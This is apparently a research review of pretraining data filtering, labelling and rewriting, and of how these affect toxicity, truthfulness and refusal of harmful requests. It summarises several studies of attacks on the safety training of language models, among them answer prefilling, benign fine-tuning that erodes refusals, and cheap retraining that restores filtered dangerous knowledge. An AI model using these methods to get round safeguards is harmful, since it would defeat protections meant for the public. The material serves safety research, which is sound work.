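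In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on the same archive of 4chan posts. Fortune (2022) quotes his conclusion that this "definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". The model card, *GPT-4chan*, by ykilcher, reports that the model significantly outperforms GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA.

This is poor evidence that toxic text makes a model truthful. The Gradient describes the advantage as slight and notes that the test was multiple choice. The model scored 22.5%, about what random guessing would give. In the original TruthfulQA tests, larger models did worse than smaller ones, apparently because they had learnt more of the popular misconceptions. Training on 4chan posts may have raised the score by making the model less likely to repeat those misconceptions, without teaching it any correct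 answers. Fortune reports that Kilcher himself acknowledged the benchmark might be at fault.

The GPT-4chan model card suggests that text is likely to be toxic if it is much more probable under GPT-4chan than under the original GPT-J, and early experiments with this comparison looked promising. A developer could therefore train a separate model on toxic text and use it as a detector to keep such text out of the main model's training data. Falsehood would be harder to detect this way, because a detector trained on false articles might learn their subjects and style instead of their errors.

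The main reason to doubt that the result carries over to false text is that many false claims are written in the same style as true ones. A 4chan post is easy to tell from a C4 page, which may be why a polite prompt worked so well on the exposed model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* lists non-factual text that looks identical to high-quality text as an example of data that could do harm, but did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl.

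Suppressing toxicity is also easier than correcting a falsehood. A model can replace an insult with almost any other text, but it can correct a false answer only if it has learned the true one. If false text in pretraining has weakened that knowledge, a better truth direction won't restore it.

The starting corpus also differs. C4 had been filtered for offensive words, so adding 4chan posts made a scarce kind of text common. Developers rarely filter for truth, and models trained on ordinary web text already have directions that can make their answers more truthful. Adding more falsehoods to such a corpus would probably help less than adding toxic text did, even if the same mechanism is at work.

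## Rewriting or labelling harmful text instead of removing it

Developers can judge a text harmful and still let the model learn from it. They can label the text as harmful, so that the model learns it as an example of something to avoid, or rewrite it, keeping the information but changing the presentation. Either method could in principle teach a model to recognise bad text without training it to write the same way.

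### Labels in front of the text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of the Pile. They used a classifier to score every sentence for toxicity and, based on the score, put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. To get clean text from the trained model, they started each output with the "good" marker, and the model continued with the kind of sentence that had followed this marker in training.

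If a model imitated its corpus perfectly, labelling the flagged documents would make its output no cleaner than removing them. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 60 of 1,000 documents, and 1.1% of the rest were toxic. If those 940 documents got the "good" marker, the model would write toxic text 1.1% of the time after this marker, just as it would if a filter had removed the other 60. Labelling can only help through what the model learns from those 60 documents, such as facts, vocabulary or the difference between the two kinds of text.

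Labelling did slightly better than filtering, which came second among the five methods that Korbak and colleagues tried. The ordinary model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for the model trained on labelled text. The labelled model was also slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, while the filtered model was worse. But the same classifier labelled the training text and scored the output, so the results miss any toxicity it can't detect.

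In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues added plain-English toxicity labels to the pretraining data of models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They scored 2,000-token samples with Perspective API. They put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before most samples that scored at least 0.5, and one such as "This is a non-toxic post" before most that scored below 0.1. About two thirds of the corpus got no label. Another version used "toxicity: 0.5" and "toxicity: 0.1" instead of sentences. For comparison, they also made a filtered corpus by replacing the 4.1% of samples that scored at least 0.5 with less toxic ones.

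The table shows relative changes from an ordinary model, averaged over four models. The first column gives the change in the probability that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic.

| Method | Toxic output | Detection of offensive text |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering with replacement | −17% | +2.5% |
| Numerical label | −54% | +1.4% |
| Written label | −61% | +1.3% |

Nearly all of the labels' effect depended on using them again at generation time. When the researchers left the non-toxic label out of the prompt, the reduction in toxicity from written labels shrank by 54 points to about 7%, less than filtering achieved. A labelled base model is therefore almost as toxic as an ordinary one unless the prompt includes the non-toxic label. Someone could also use the toxic label to make the model write toxic text. The polite prompt in the 4chan experiment may have worked in a similar way, with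 the forum's distinctive style serving as the label.

The models trained on the least toxic text detected it best, which is evidence against the exposure hypothesis. In a separate run, the researchers removed 2.5% of documents without replacing them, and detection fell by 8%. If both results hold, deleting data harmed detection more than the absence of toxic text did. But the test may be too noisy to tell. In the models with 8.3 billion parameters, detection improved by 11.5% with filtering and 12.7% with labels, far more than in the smaller models.

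### Rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons

*Safety Pretraining* combines rewriting and labelling with new teaching material. The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models, mainly on educational web pages, code and mathematics. A language model and a smaller classifier each rated the pages from 0 (suitable for everyone) to 5 (content such as hate speech or instructions for crimes), and the researchers used the higher rating.

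Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote pages rated 1 to 3 in a dozen styles, such as a textbook chapter or a podcast, and added explanations of why the subject was sensitive. One page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains what lynchings were. The opening of this conversation leaves out the city, the year and the number of victims, so a rewritten page can lose facts even when the model is told to keep them.

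The researchers turned pages rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They also turned these dialogues into "moral education" articles about the ethical principles involved. They inserted a special marker meaning "potentially unsafe content" at 5% of positions in harmful text and never in safe text.

After pretraining, every model went through instruction tuning that included refusals of harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school maths problems. This often weakens refusals, although the problems contain nothing harmful. They measured the attack success rate afterwards:

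| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| … plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| … plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| … plus moral education | 20.0% |
| … plus harmfulness tags | about 8% |

### How the tag steers decoding

Unlike the labels in the two earlier studies, the harmfulness tag can appear anywhere in a passage, so the model has to judge the text so far to predict it. Tags fill 5% of the positions in harmful text and none in safe text. For a well-trained model that has not yet seen a tag in the passage, the probability that the next token is a tag should be roughly

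0.05 × the probability that the passage is harmful.

A tag probability of 4% would thus correspond to a model estimate of about 80% that the passage is harmful, so pretraining has in effect trained the language model to detect harmful text itself.

The decoding method, SafeBeam, uses this signal while the model writes. Like ordinary beam search, it keeps several partial answers and extends each one by a token at every step. It then looks up the probability of the tag after each extended answer, discards the half with the highest values, and keeps the most likely of the rest. Suppose there are four candidates:

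| Candidate | Relative likelihood | Probability of the tag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 4.0% | Discarded |
| B | 0.30 | 0.2% | Kept |
| C | 0.20 | 3.0% | Discarded |
| D | 0.10 | 0.5% | Kept |

Ordinary decoding would rank A above B, but SafeBeam continues with B. Because the method only ranks candidates against one another, it would keep two of the four and discard the other two even if all four were harmful or all four were harmless.

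### Did the filtered model fail for lack of exposure?

The researchers were surprised that training only on the safest pages raised the attack success rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. They attribute this to the model never seeing unsafe patterns and so not learning how to respond to them. This explanation applies the exposure hypothesis to refusals, but the experiment gives it little support.

The filtered model did learn to refuse. The researchers say all their models had attack success rates near zero after instruction tuning, although they also say that the maths problems nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's rate, which would put its starting point closer to 10%. Post-training had apparently supplied whatever the filtered corpus lacked. The 43.8% reflects how much of that training wore off during later fine-tuning, which matters for safety but is a separate question from whether the model could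 recognise harmful requests.

The raw corpus contained more unfiltered harmful text than any of the next four corpora, but the model trained on it complied with 38.8% of requests, only five points less than the filtered model's 43.8%. This small difference suggests that exposure to harmful text wasn't the main influence, though the researchers don't report how much the rate varies between training runs. Adding rewritten pages, refusals and moral education lowered the rate much more, from 43.8% to 20.0%, without restoring the original harmful pages.

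All three additions show the model what harm looks like and also teach it what to do about it. The refusal dialogues have the same form as the test, a harmful request followed by an answer. The model that wrote the new material had itself been safety-trained, so some of the gain may come from imitating that model. To separate the effect of exposure from the effect of teaching, the researchers could have added the refusals and moral lessons to the raw corpus, or added an equal amount of rewritten text about harmless subjects.

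The safest subset differs from the full corpus in topic too. A page is rated 1 for mild profanity or a casual mention of alcohol, and 2 for a brief reference to politics or religion. Keeping only pages rated 0 removes all of these along with the hate speech. Because each page received the higher of two ratings, the filter probably removed many harmless pages as well. The remaining text contains less about the ordinary conflicts and temptations in which harmful requests arise, and this may matter more to a model trained on it than whether the worst pages are included.

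Sam, Goyal and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). Before any post-training, the model trained only on safe pages was again the most likely to complete harmful prompts. But the other models had all been trained on rewritten pages and refusals at some point, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exposure to harmful text either.

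The last step, from 20.0% to about 8%, is the strongest evidence for showing a model labelled harmful text, because the tags seem to bring the original pages back into the corpus. Sam and colleagues also found that tags from the start of pretraining gave the clearest linear separation between safe and harmful text in the model's activations. But this step simultaneously added tags to the pretraining data, tagged examples to the instruction data, and SafeBeam during generation.

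The researchers trained a model that saw tags only in fine-tuning, and its attack success rate was about 30%. They conclude that tags must be part of pretraining. But they call this model's pretraining standard, which suggests that it also lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. If so, it is fairer to compare the reductions, which were from 38.8% to 30% with tags in fine-tuning only and from 20.0% to 8% with tags in pretraining as well. Tags in pretraining still look better, but by much less than the gap between 30% and 8%. Fine-tuning on maths problems is also a mild test, and O'Brien and colleagues later retested the released models in *Deep Ignorance*.

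The effect on factual knowledge is unclear. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model trained on raw data answered 35.2% of questions correctly, the one trained on filtered data 34.6%, and the one trained with rewritten pages 33.0%. Sam and colleagues found the opposite. Their model whose training included rewritten pages and other safety data from the start scored 12.7%, while one trained only on safe pages scored 6.0%. Neither study tested its models on common misconceptions.

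### A world in which safe facts imply harmful ones

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas in *Beyond Safe Data* using invented drugs and health outcomes, so that they knew exactly which statements were harmful. They trained models with 135 million parameters on statements linking the drugs to the outcomes. "Drug B leads to heart failure" counts as safe, because a patient may need the warning. The reverse, "heart failure can be caused by drug B", counts as harmful, because someone who wants to hurt another person could use it to choose a drug.

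The researchers pretrained one model on a corpus without the harmful statements. In another corpus, they reworded these statements to describe the outcome as dangerous. A third corpus was filtered like the first but had regular safety labels, which the researchers also used in post-training. They then attacked each model by writing the first word or label of its answer, and separately by fine-tuning it on harmless data:

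| Corpus | Attack success: start of answer supplied | Attack success: harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Filtered and labelled | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The filtered model could still give harmful answers because it had learnt the same facts in the other direction. Removing every mention of an unsafe outcome prevented this, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Rewriting did worse than filtering, whereas in *Safety Pretraining* it did better. This is probably because the information itself is what's harmful in this world, and the drug's name is still in the text when a warning is added.

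The labelled model's pretraining corpus contained no harmful statements, so exposure to them can't explain its success. Its labels also come after the text they describe, which trains the model to classify that text, whereas the "good" and "bad" markers come first and train the model to write text that fits them. During generation, the model periodically classifies its own answer, and an "unsafe" label ends the answer.

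Li, Tang and colleagues also pretrained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, adding a verdict after every hundred words or so. It resisted attacks better than both an ordinary model and the released model from *Safety Pretraining*. Since the post-training differed as well, the comparison doesn't show how much the verdicts in pretraining contributed.

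### Rewriting insults and penalising tokens

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrite toxic passages while trying to keep their meaning. A language model generates new versions, and a small model trained on hate speech helps it avoid toxic words. The researchers then choose the version that best combines low toxicity with similarity to the original. They describe this as cleaning pretraining data, but they tested it by fine-tuning existing models on the rewritten text.

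Fine-tuning GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, cut the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 0.54 to 0.18, compared with 0.42 for the best earlier method. It also made the writing worse. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another model, rose from 17.5 to 21.5, and the variety of three-word phrases fell by half. Shao and colleagues did not compare rewriting with removal, or with fine-tuning on ordinary polite text, so the benefit may not come from preserving the original meaning.

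*IF-GUIDE*, the method that suppresses the worst tokens during training, finds them with *influence functions*, which estimate how giving a training token slightly more weight would change the model's behaviour. The researchers calculate each token's influence on toxic continuations and subtract its influence on harmless ones, which filters out common words that affect everything. They select at most 2% of the tokens, including the worst tokens' immediate neighbours. Training then lowers log *p*, the logarithm of the token's predicted probability, for selected tokens and raises it as usual for the rest.

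In a one-billion-parameter model, the most toxic of 25 continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.585 without treatment, 0.375 after filtering and 0.118 with *IF-GUIDE*. But *IF-GUIDE* raised perplexity on ordinary web text from 18.7 to 22.2, while filtering left it almost unchanged at 18.6.

The same study contains a direct test of control after filtering. The researchers trained models with 160 million parameters on one billion tokens of web text, then applied DPO with preference data aimed at toxicity, which the 4chan study had not tried:

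| Pretraining | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Perplexity after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.557 | 0.348 | 26.5 |
| Filtered | 0.339 | 0.233 | 26.2 |
| *IF-GUIDE* | 0.101 | 0.077 | 27.3 |

DPO reduced toxicity by 38% in the ordinary model and 31% in the filtered one, but the ordinary model still ended up more toxic, at almost the same perplexity. This supports the view that filtering reduces control only slightly. It doesn't contradict the 4chan result outright, since nobody added forum text here and the filter used the same classifier that scored the output. But it shows that filtered models don't all respond to DPO as poorly as the clean model in the 4chan study did.

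Penalising toxic tokens can also make later steering unpredictable, so a developer who applies a standard steering method without checking its effect could increase toxicity. The researchers computed a difference-of-averages direction for toxicity in the one-billion-parameter model. Pushing away from this direction lowered toxicity in the ordinary model but raised it to the maximum in the *IF-GUIDE* model. The *IF-GUIDE* model had apparently learnt to use this direction to suppress toxic words, so steering away from it removed the suppression.

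### What labels for falsehood would need

None of these studies measured whether labels make a model more truthful. Korbak and colleagues mention falsehoods among the things they want models to avoid, but they tested toxicity, personal information and the formatting of Python code, for which automatic scorers exist. Their method would work with any score for a sentence, but it still lacks a scorer that can judge truth.

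The safety scale in *Safety Pretraining* gives conspiracy theories a 4 and mild medical advice without professional endorsement a 2, but it has no criterion for whether a claim is true, so its ratings can't substitute for labels of truth. Detoxification could even make a falsehood look more trustworthy, for example by removing the insult from "Nobody ever landed on the Moon, you idiots."

The damage from wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random. The probe in the earlier example classified 10,000 statements, 100 of them false, with 95% accuracy. A labeller with the same accuracy would mark 9,410 of these statements true, and only 5 of those would be false, so a model that writes in the style of this group would be very accurate. But most of the statements the labeller marked false would be true, so the "false" label would teach the model little about falsehood, and detection might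 not improve at all.

Errors that the labeller shares with the corpus are much worse. Suppose 60 pages repeat a myth and 40 correct it. A labeller that classifies the myth as true will label the 60 pages "true" and the 40 "false". A model that matched the corpus would answer correctly 40% of the time without labels, but never after the "true" label. Filtering with the same labeller would have the same result. Language models are the only practical labellers for a pretraining corpus, and they are likely to reproduce popular misconceptions because they learnt from similar text.

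A labeller, like a truth filter, would have to judge whether each claim was true as of a particular date. Labelling claims with finer grades of confidence may not help. Prabhumoye and colleagues reduced their smallest model's toxic output by 36% with two numerical labels, but by only 7% with exact scores such as 0.67.

Labelling sources takes less work than labelling claims, and *Physics of Language Models* found that marking useful text helped a model learn from a corpus full of junk. But a source label can't correct an error that reliable sources share, and it gives a false sentence in a good newspaper the same label as the true sentences around it.

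Rewriting a false page as a correction would give the model the right answer along with the error. But someone has to know the right answer, and repeating the myth might strengthen the association the correction is meant to break, much as the warnings in the invented medical world still taught the model which drug was dangerous. A more encouraging precedent is the work of Ye and colleagues, who trained maths models on mistakes followed immediately by corrections. Well-documented myths would be the natural place to try this, because fact-checkers have already written the corrections and a labeller would only need to recognise the claim.

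## Removing knowledge of a subject rather than a kind of behaviour

Filtering has worked better against subjects, such as dangerous biology or medicine, than against styles of writing, such as abuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that filtering seems to limit broad domains of knowledge more effectively than narrower behaviours. Falsehood belongs to both groups, because a model can learn a myth, and repeating it is a behaviour. One of the experiments on filtering out a subject also tested control directly by training filtered and unfiltered models to refuse questions.

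### A model trained without dangerous biology

*Deep Ignorance* compares models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. One model was trained on all of this text. For the others, a filter dropped every web page that contained at least two of about 6,000 technical terms. In a test, this word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The filter removed 8.4% of the web pages.

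The "strong" filter applied the same list to the final 50 billion tokens. The "weak" filter sent the documents flagged in that final stage to a classifier, which restored about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of background knowledge related to biological threats. Many of its questions are easy to guess, and always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. The researchers therefore separated out 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone:

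| WMDP-Bio questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Guessable from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The remaining 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

Guessing would score 25%, so on the harder questions filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. In another version of the test, the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models scored close to chance. The unfiltered model scored only 36.3% in that version, so it had a smaller advantage for filtering to remove.

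Scores on other tests changed little. With the weak filter, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 45.7% to 44.7%, and scores on three tests of common sense and reading rose slightly.

*Deep Ignorance* also reports that the filtered models still had noticeably less knowledge of the removed subject than the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about it. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining failed much sooner. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid their effects, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

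The filtered models could still use information in a prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models did little better than chance, but with them they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. This is good for truthfulness because a model that knows little about a subject can still answer correctly if the system gives it a reliable source.

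These models had no separate instruction tuning, and the researchers did not test whether the models could be trained to refuse. The results therefore show what knowledge a filtered model has and how long the gaps last, but not how easily developers can control its behaviour.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect from removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to the level of random guessing, with no significant loss on tests of harmless subjects.

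A classifier that does well on artificial test documents may still filter real pretraining data badly, which matters for anyone planning a truth filter. In Chen and colleagues' work, the classifier that did best on artificial documents was a large model given written instructions. When they used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the filter stopped working, and the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real web pages.

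### Filtering single tokens

Medical knowledge is spread thinly across the web. Rathi and Radford found that 77% of the documents in their corpus contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore misses scattered medical sentences and removes a lot of non-medical text.

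Loss masking and token removal both change the training loss. Ordinary pretraining adds up −log *p*(*x*ₜ) over every token *x*ₜ, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to that token based on the text before it. Both methods instead minimise

*L* = −Σ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens),

where *m*ₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model gets no reward for predicting a medical token correctly.

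Suppose the classifier marks the words "inserted the catheter" in "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch". With loss masking, the model still reads the whole sentence and is trained to predict "before" and "lunch" from the words that precede them, so it can learn something about catheters if that helps it predict those two words. With removal, the model reads "The nurse", three placeholders and "before lunch". It learns nothing about catheters from this sentence, but the sentence it trains on is incomplete.

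The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the damage to medical knowledge by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model trained with removal, this was about 1/7,000 of the compute used to train it, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

In these experiments the amount of training data grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. A factor of 7,000 in compute therefore corresponds to a factor of about 84 in size, and the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the main series, so the factor of 7,000 seems to depend on extrapolating a trend line. The measure also overstates the effect of token filtering, which directly reduces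 how much the model is trained to predict medical words.

Other tests confirm that the filtered models knew little medicine. After instruction tuning, they scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on science and humanities questions outside biology and medicine. Their free-form answers to health questions were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Some were incoherent, and others were fluent but false, such as one that linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease.

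A model that lacks a fact may generate a made-up answer in the confident style of its training text. Filtering out a subject can therefore increase false statements about it unless post-training also teaches the model to decline to answer.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their 1.8-billion-parameter models, already trained to chat, on two sets of questions. One set paired health questions that people commonly type into search engines with one-sentence refusals, and the other paired general questions from the Alpaca instruction dataset with normal answers. They then asked the models new questions of both kinds and used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to identify the refusals. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds.

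| Pretraining | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | None to speak of |
| Document filtering | Only slightly above its rate for other questions | Many |

The model trained on the least medical text learnt the refusal rule best. The exposure hypothesis predicts that the unfiltered model would learn it best, because it had the most medical knowledge. This is the clearest case in the literature of a filter improving control.

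Token removal doubled the refusal rate, so the unfiltered model must have refused at most half of the health questions after its training. That is poor performance on a simple rule, and a developer would normally train for longer. The experiment shows that token removal makes refusal easier to learn from a fixed amount of training, but a longer run might have closed the gap.

The document-filtered model is the more worrying case, since most developers who filter remove whole documents. It did not learn to distinguish the two kinds of question. In a second version, the researchers trained the models to output a single refusal token instead of a sentence. Removal again worked best, but the document-filtered model did better than before and was only slightly worse than the unfiltered one. Its earlier failure may therefore have come from the form of the answer as well as from missing knowledge.

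### What the model recognises

Rathi and Radford suggest that a model that barely knows medicine can seem to recognise the subject because it separates words it was trained on from words it rarely or never saw. "Catheter" is unfamiliar to such a model, and fine-tuning only has to teach it to refuse when unfamiliar words appear.

This explanation fits the order of the results. Removal takes almost all specialised medical words out of the training text, so they stand out most. Loss masking keeps those words in the input, where the model still learns from them indirectly, so they stand out less. Document filtering leaves medical words scattered through general pages, and the model is trained to predict them like any other words, so they stand out least.

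A further test supports this. Probes could pick out medical text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but probes trained to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers did much worse on the token-filtered models than on the unfiltered one. The token-filtered models apparently encoded that a text was unfamiliar, but not what it was about. The subfield test used only the smallest models, with 61 million parameters, so larger ones may do better.

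If the model refuses questions because they look unfamiliar, it should also refuse harmless questions about rare subjects or invented words. Alpaca's general questions would seldom reveal this. A developer also couldn't teach such a model to refuse some medical questions and answer others, for instance to withhold advice on doses but explain how to treat a burn.

Toxic and false text lack such a cue because both consist mostly of ordinary words. The refusal result therefore can't carry over to falsehood through the same mechanism.

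This may also apply to another part of truthfulness. Developers want models to say "I don't know" instead of making something up, which requires a model to recognise that a subject is unfamiliar. A model that knows nothing about a subject might learn to admit this more easily than one that has picked up scraps of it. The refusal experiment is some evidence for this, although the researchers trained the models to refuse a topic, not to judge their own ignorance.

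### How cheaply the knowledge comes back

The models from *Deep Ignorance* resisted 10,000 steps of retraining, but a run of that length would cost only about $50 in computing, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. This assumes that someone already has suitable text. *Deep Ignorance* argues that the text may be the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

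In their own experiments, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without proteins from viruses. These models learn to fill in missing parts of a protein's sequence, much as a language model fills in words. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins, and the difference grew with model size. When the filter removed only some groups of viruses, the models got worse mostly on those groups.

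Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost less than $80. Larger models cost more to restore, so the expense could become substantial for much bigger ones. Most data in this field is public, so the main expense is computing.

The $80 cost is discouraging for a developer who filters to keep dangerous knowledge from attackers, but mildly reassuring for one who cares about truthfulness. If a filter removes too many true pages about a subject, the developer can train on them later at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

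Estimates of recovery depend heavily on how it is measured. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents from the training data of models with up to 1 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. In *Deep Ignorance*, 300 million tokens failed to restore test scores. The models and subjects differ, but a likely reason for the gap is that predicting a paper's wording depends largely on vocabulary and style, which a model learns quickly. A model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar could therefore stop refusing medical questions after very little further training, well before it had learnt much medicine.

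Glarou and Jaggi point out that filtering gives a model no signal about how to behave on the missing subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they therefore added one step that made the text of some of the removed documents less probable. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens of medical papers to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The loss on general text barely changed, but the model had less knowledge of biology than the one trained with filtering alone.

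This is a kind of exposure, since the model processes bad text throughout pretraining, but it learns to avoid the text rather than imitate it. The researchers measured how much knowledge the model lost, but not whether it could later learn to refuse. Lowering the probability of a false sentence would also be riskier than doing the same to a medical paper, because most of the sentence's words could just as easily appear in a true one.

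### Tendencies and knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* proposes a reason why filtering works on biology but gives mixed results on toxicity. Precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, and a model that never sees them can't reconstruct their contents. A tendency, such as being rude or trying to comply with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge, so a model can show it without having seen the worst examples. On this view, the exposure hypothesis may hold for tendencies but not for knowledge.

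To test the idea, the researchers took two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, where filtering alone had slightly increased compliance with harmful requests after later fine-tuning. One was pretrained on raw data and the other on filtered data, and both then received the same kind of instruction tuning. The researchers tried several kinds of attack and scored the responses to 250 harmful requests by whether the model tried to help and how well it succeeded.

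The filtered model and its variants were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning attacks, and much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. This vulnerability resembles the result with the biology abstracts, except that those filtered models readily used facts from the prompt, while these followed a pattern of behaviour. A post-training method that disrupts the model's activations on harmful text protected the models well, so the filtered model's weakness could be corrected.

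The distinction is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears, because the biology experiments measured models' knowledge while the toxicity experiments mostly measured their behaviour. Filtering could look more effective for biology just because leaving a fact out of a model is easier than changing its behaviour. Only the refusal experiment measured behaviour after knowledge had been removed, and its result depended on whether the filter removed tokens or documents.

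Exposure also doesn't help with every tendency. Welbl and colleagues steered models trained on filtered and unfiltered web text, and the *IF-GUIDE* study applied preference training to such models. In both cases, the filtered models ended up less toxic. The 4chan result was the opposite. A rule that exposure helps with tendencies would need to explain this difference, and the distinction between knowledge and tendencies doesn't explain it.

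### Where falsehood belongs

A myth involves knowledge in two senses. A model can know *that* people say vitamin C prevents measles, and it can know what actually prevents measles. Stating the myth as fact is a tendency, and so is correcting a user who believes it. Different requests draw on these in different proportions:

| Request | Knowledge it needs | Tendency it needs | Likely effect of removing every page that mentions the myth |
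|---|---|---|---|
| "What prevents measles?" | The true answer | Little | Helps, or does nothing |
| "How much vitamin C should I give my son against measles?" | The true answer, and that vitamin C doesn't work | Contradicting the user | Uncertain |
| "Why do people think vitamin C prevents measles?" | The myth and its history | Discussing it without endorsing it | Hurts |

The last column contains predictions, not results. The first row's prediction follows from the biology experiments. If a falsehood appears in a limited set of documents, a model that never sees them is unlikely to produce it unprompted. Much of what tests of factual knowledge measure is of this kind, so filtering should appear to help on those tests.

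The second row is the difficult case. A model whose training data never included the myth has no stored rebuttal. It might infer from what it learned about vaccination that the question rests on a mistake, or it might accept the premise and suggest a dose. The filtered medical models are a reason for concern, since some of them gave fluent but false answers to questions they lacked the knowledge to answer. But their training data also lacked the true answers, whereas a good truth filter would keep the pages on measles vaccination.

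Keeping the true answers might also be enough for a model to detect false ones. The toy network with fixed attention learnt to tell false pairs from true ones without training on any false ones. A model can detect a contradiction it hasn't seen before. Whether it then points out the contradiction depends on a tendency that developers can train with other myths.

A truth filter for the third row would have to behave very differently from the filters in this section. A word list or topic classifier removes the page that debunks a myth along with the page that spreads it, because both use the same terms. That is acceptable when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of a subject, but not when the aim is to make it truthful.

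*Deep Ignorance* also includes a failed experiment with false text. The researchers had a language model rewrite biology papers so that the technical details were wrong, hoping that a model trained on them would be even less useful to an attacker than one trained on filtered data. They mixed these papers into the last stage of training. The false papers slightly slowed the recovery of knowledge on one test, but they often raised the model's scores on others.

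The false papers are unlikely to have taught the model correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the papers made it familiar enough with biology to guess better on multiple-choice tests. They also note that they corrupted each paper separately, so the errors did not form a consistent false account. This agrees with Krestnikov's finding that models discount scattered errors but not a single false rule.

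This suggests that the badly mistaken pages a truth filter would remove don't always harm a model's knowledge. A model can still learn a subject's vocabulary and the range of plausible answers from such a page, provided that other pages don't repeat its mistakes.

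## Exposure late in training instead of early

A developer who wants a model to see examples of error can filter them out of the web corpus and add a small amount of bad text near the end of training, with an explanation of what is wrong with it. Revising this late text also takes much less compute than revising the corpus, which would mean pretraining the model again. Pretraining took about 20,000 GPU hours for each of the main models in *Alignment Pretraining*.

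The exposure hypothesis doesn't specify when the exposure has to happen. The toy network trained on invented facts could learn little about truth from false sequences until it had memorised the true ones, so early exposure may be partly wasted. On the other hand, a model's representations might form early and be hard to change later.

### The last 500 million tokens

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, studied the last text a model sees before post-training. They took a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model already trained on 49 billion tokens and trained six copies of it, each on 500 million more tokens from a different source. One source was ordinary educational web text. Another was a safety corpus that exposed the model to harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers, along with critiques or revisions of those drafts.

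All six copies then went through the same post-training. Supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples taught them to refuse harmful requests, among other things. DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers then trained them to be more helpful. The DPO data did not target safety, and the models refused fewer harmful requests afterwards. The researchers call this loss *erosion*:

erosion = share of harmful requests refused before DPO − share refused after DPO.

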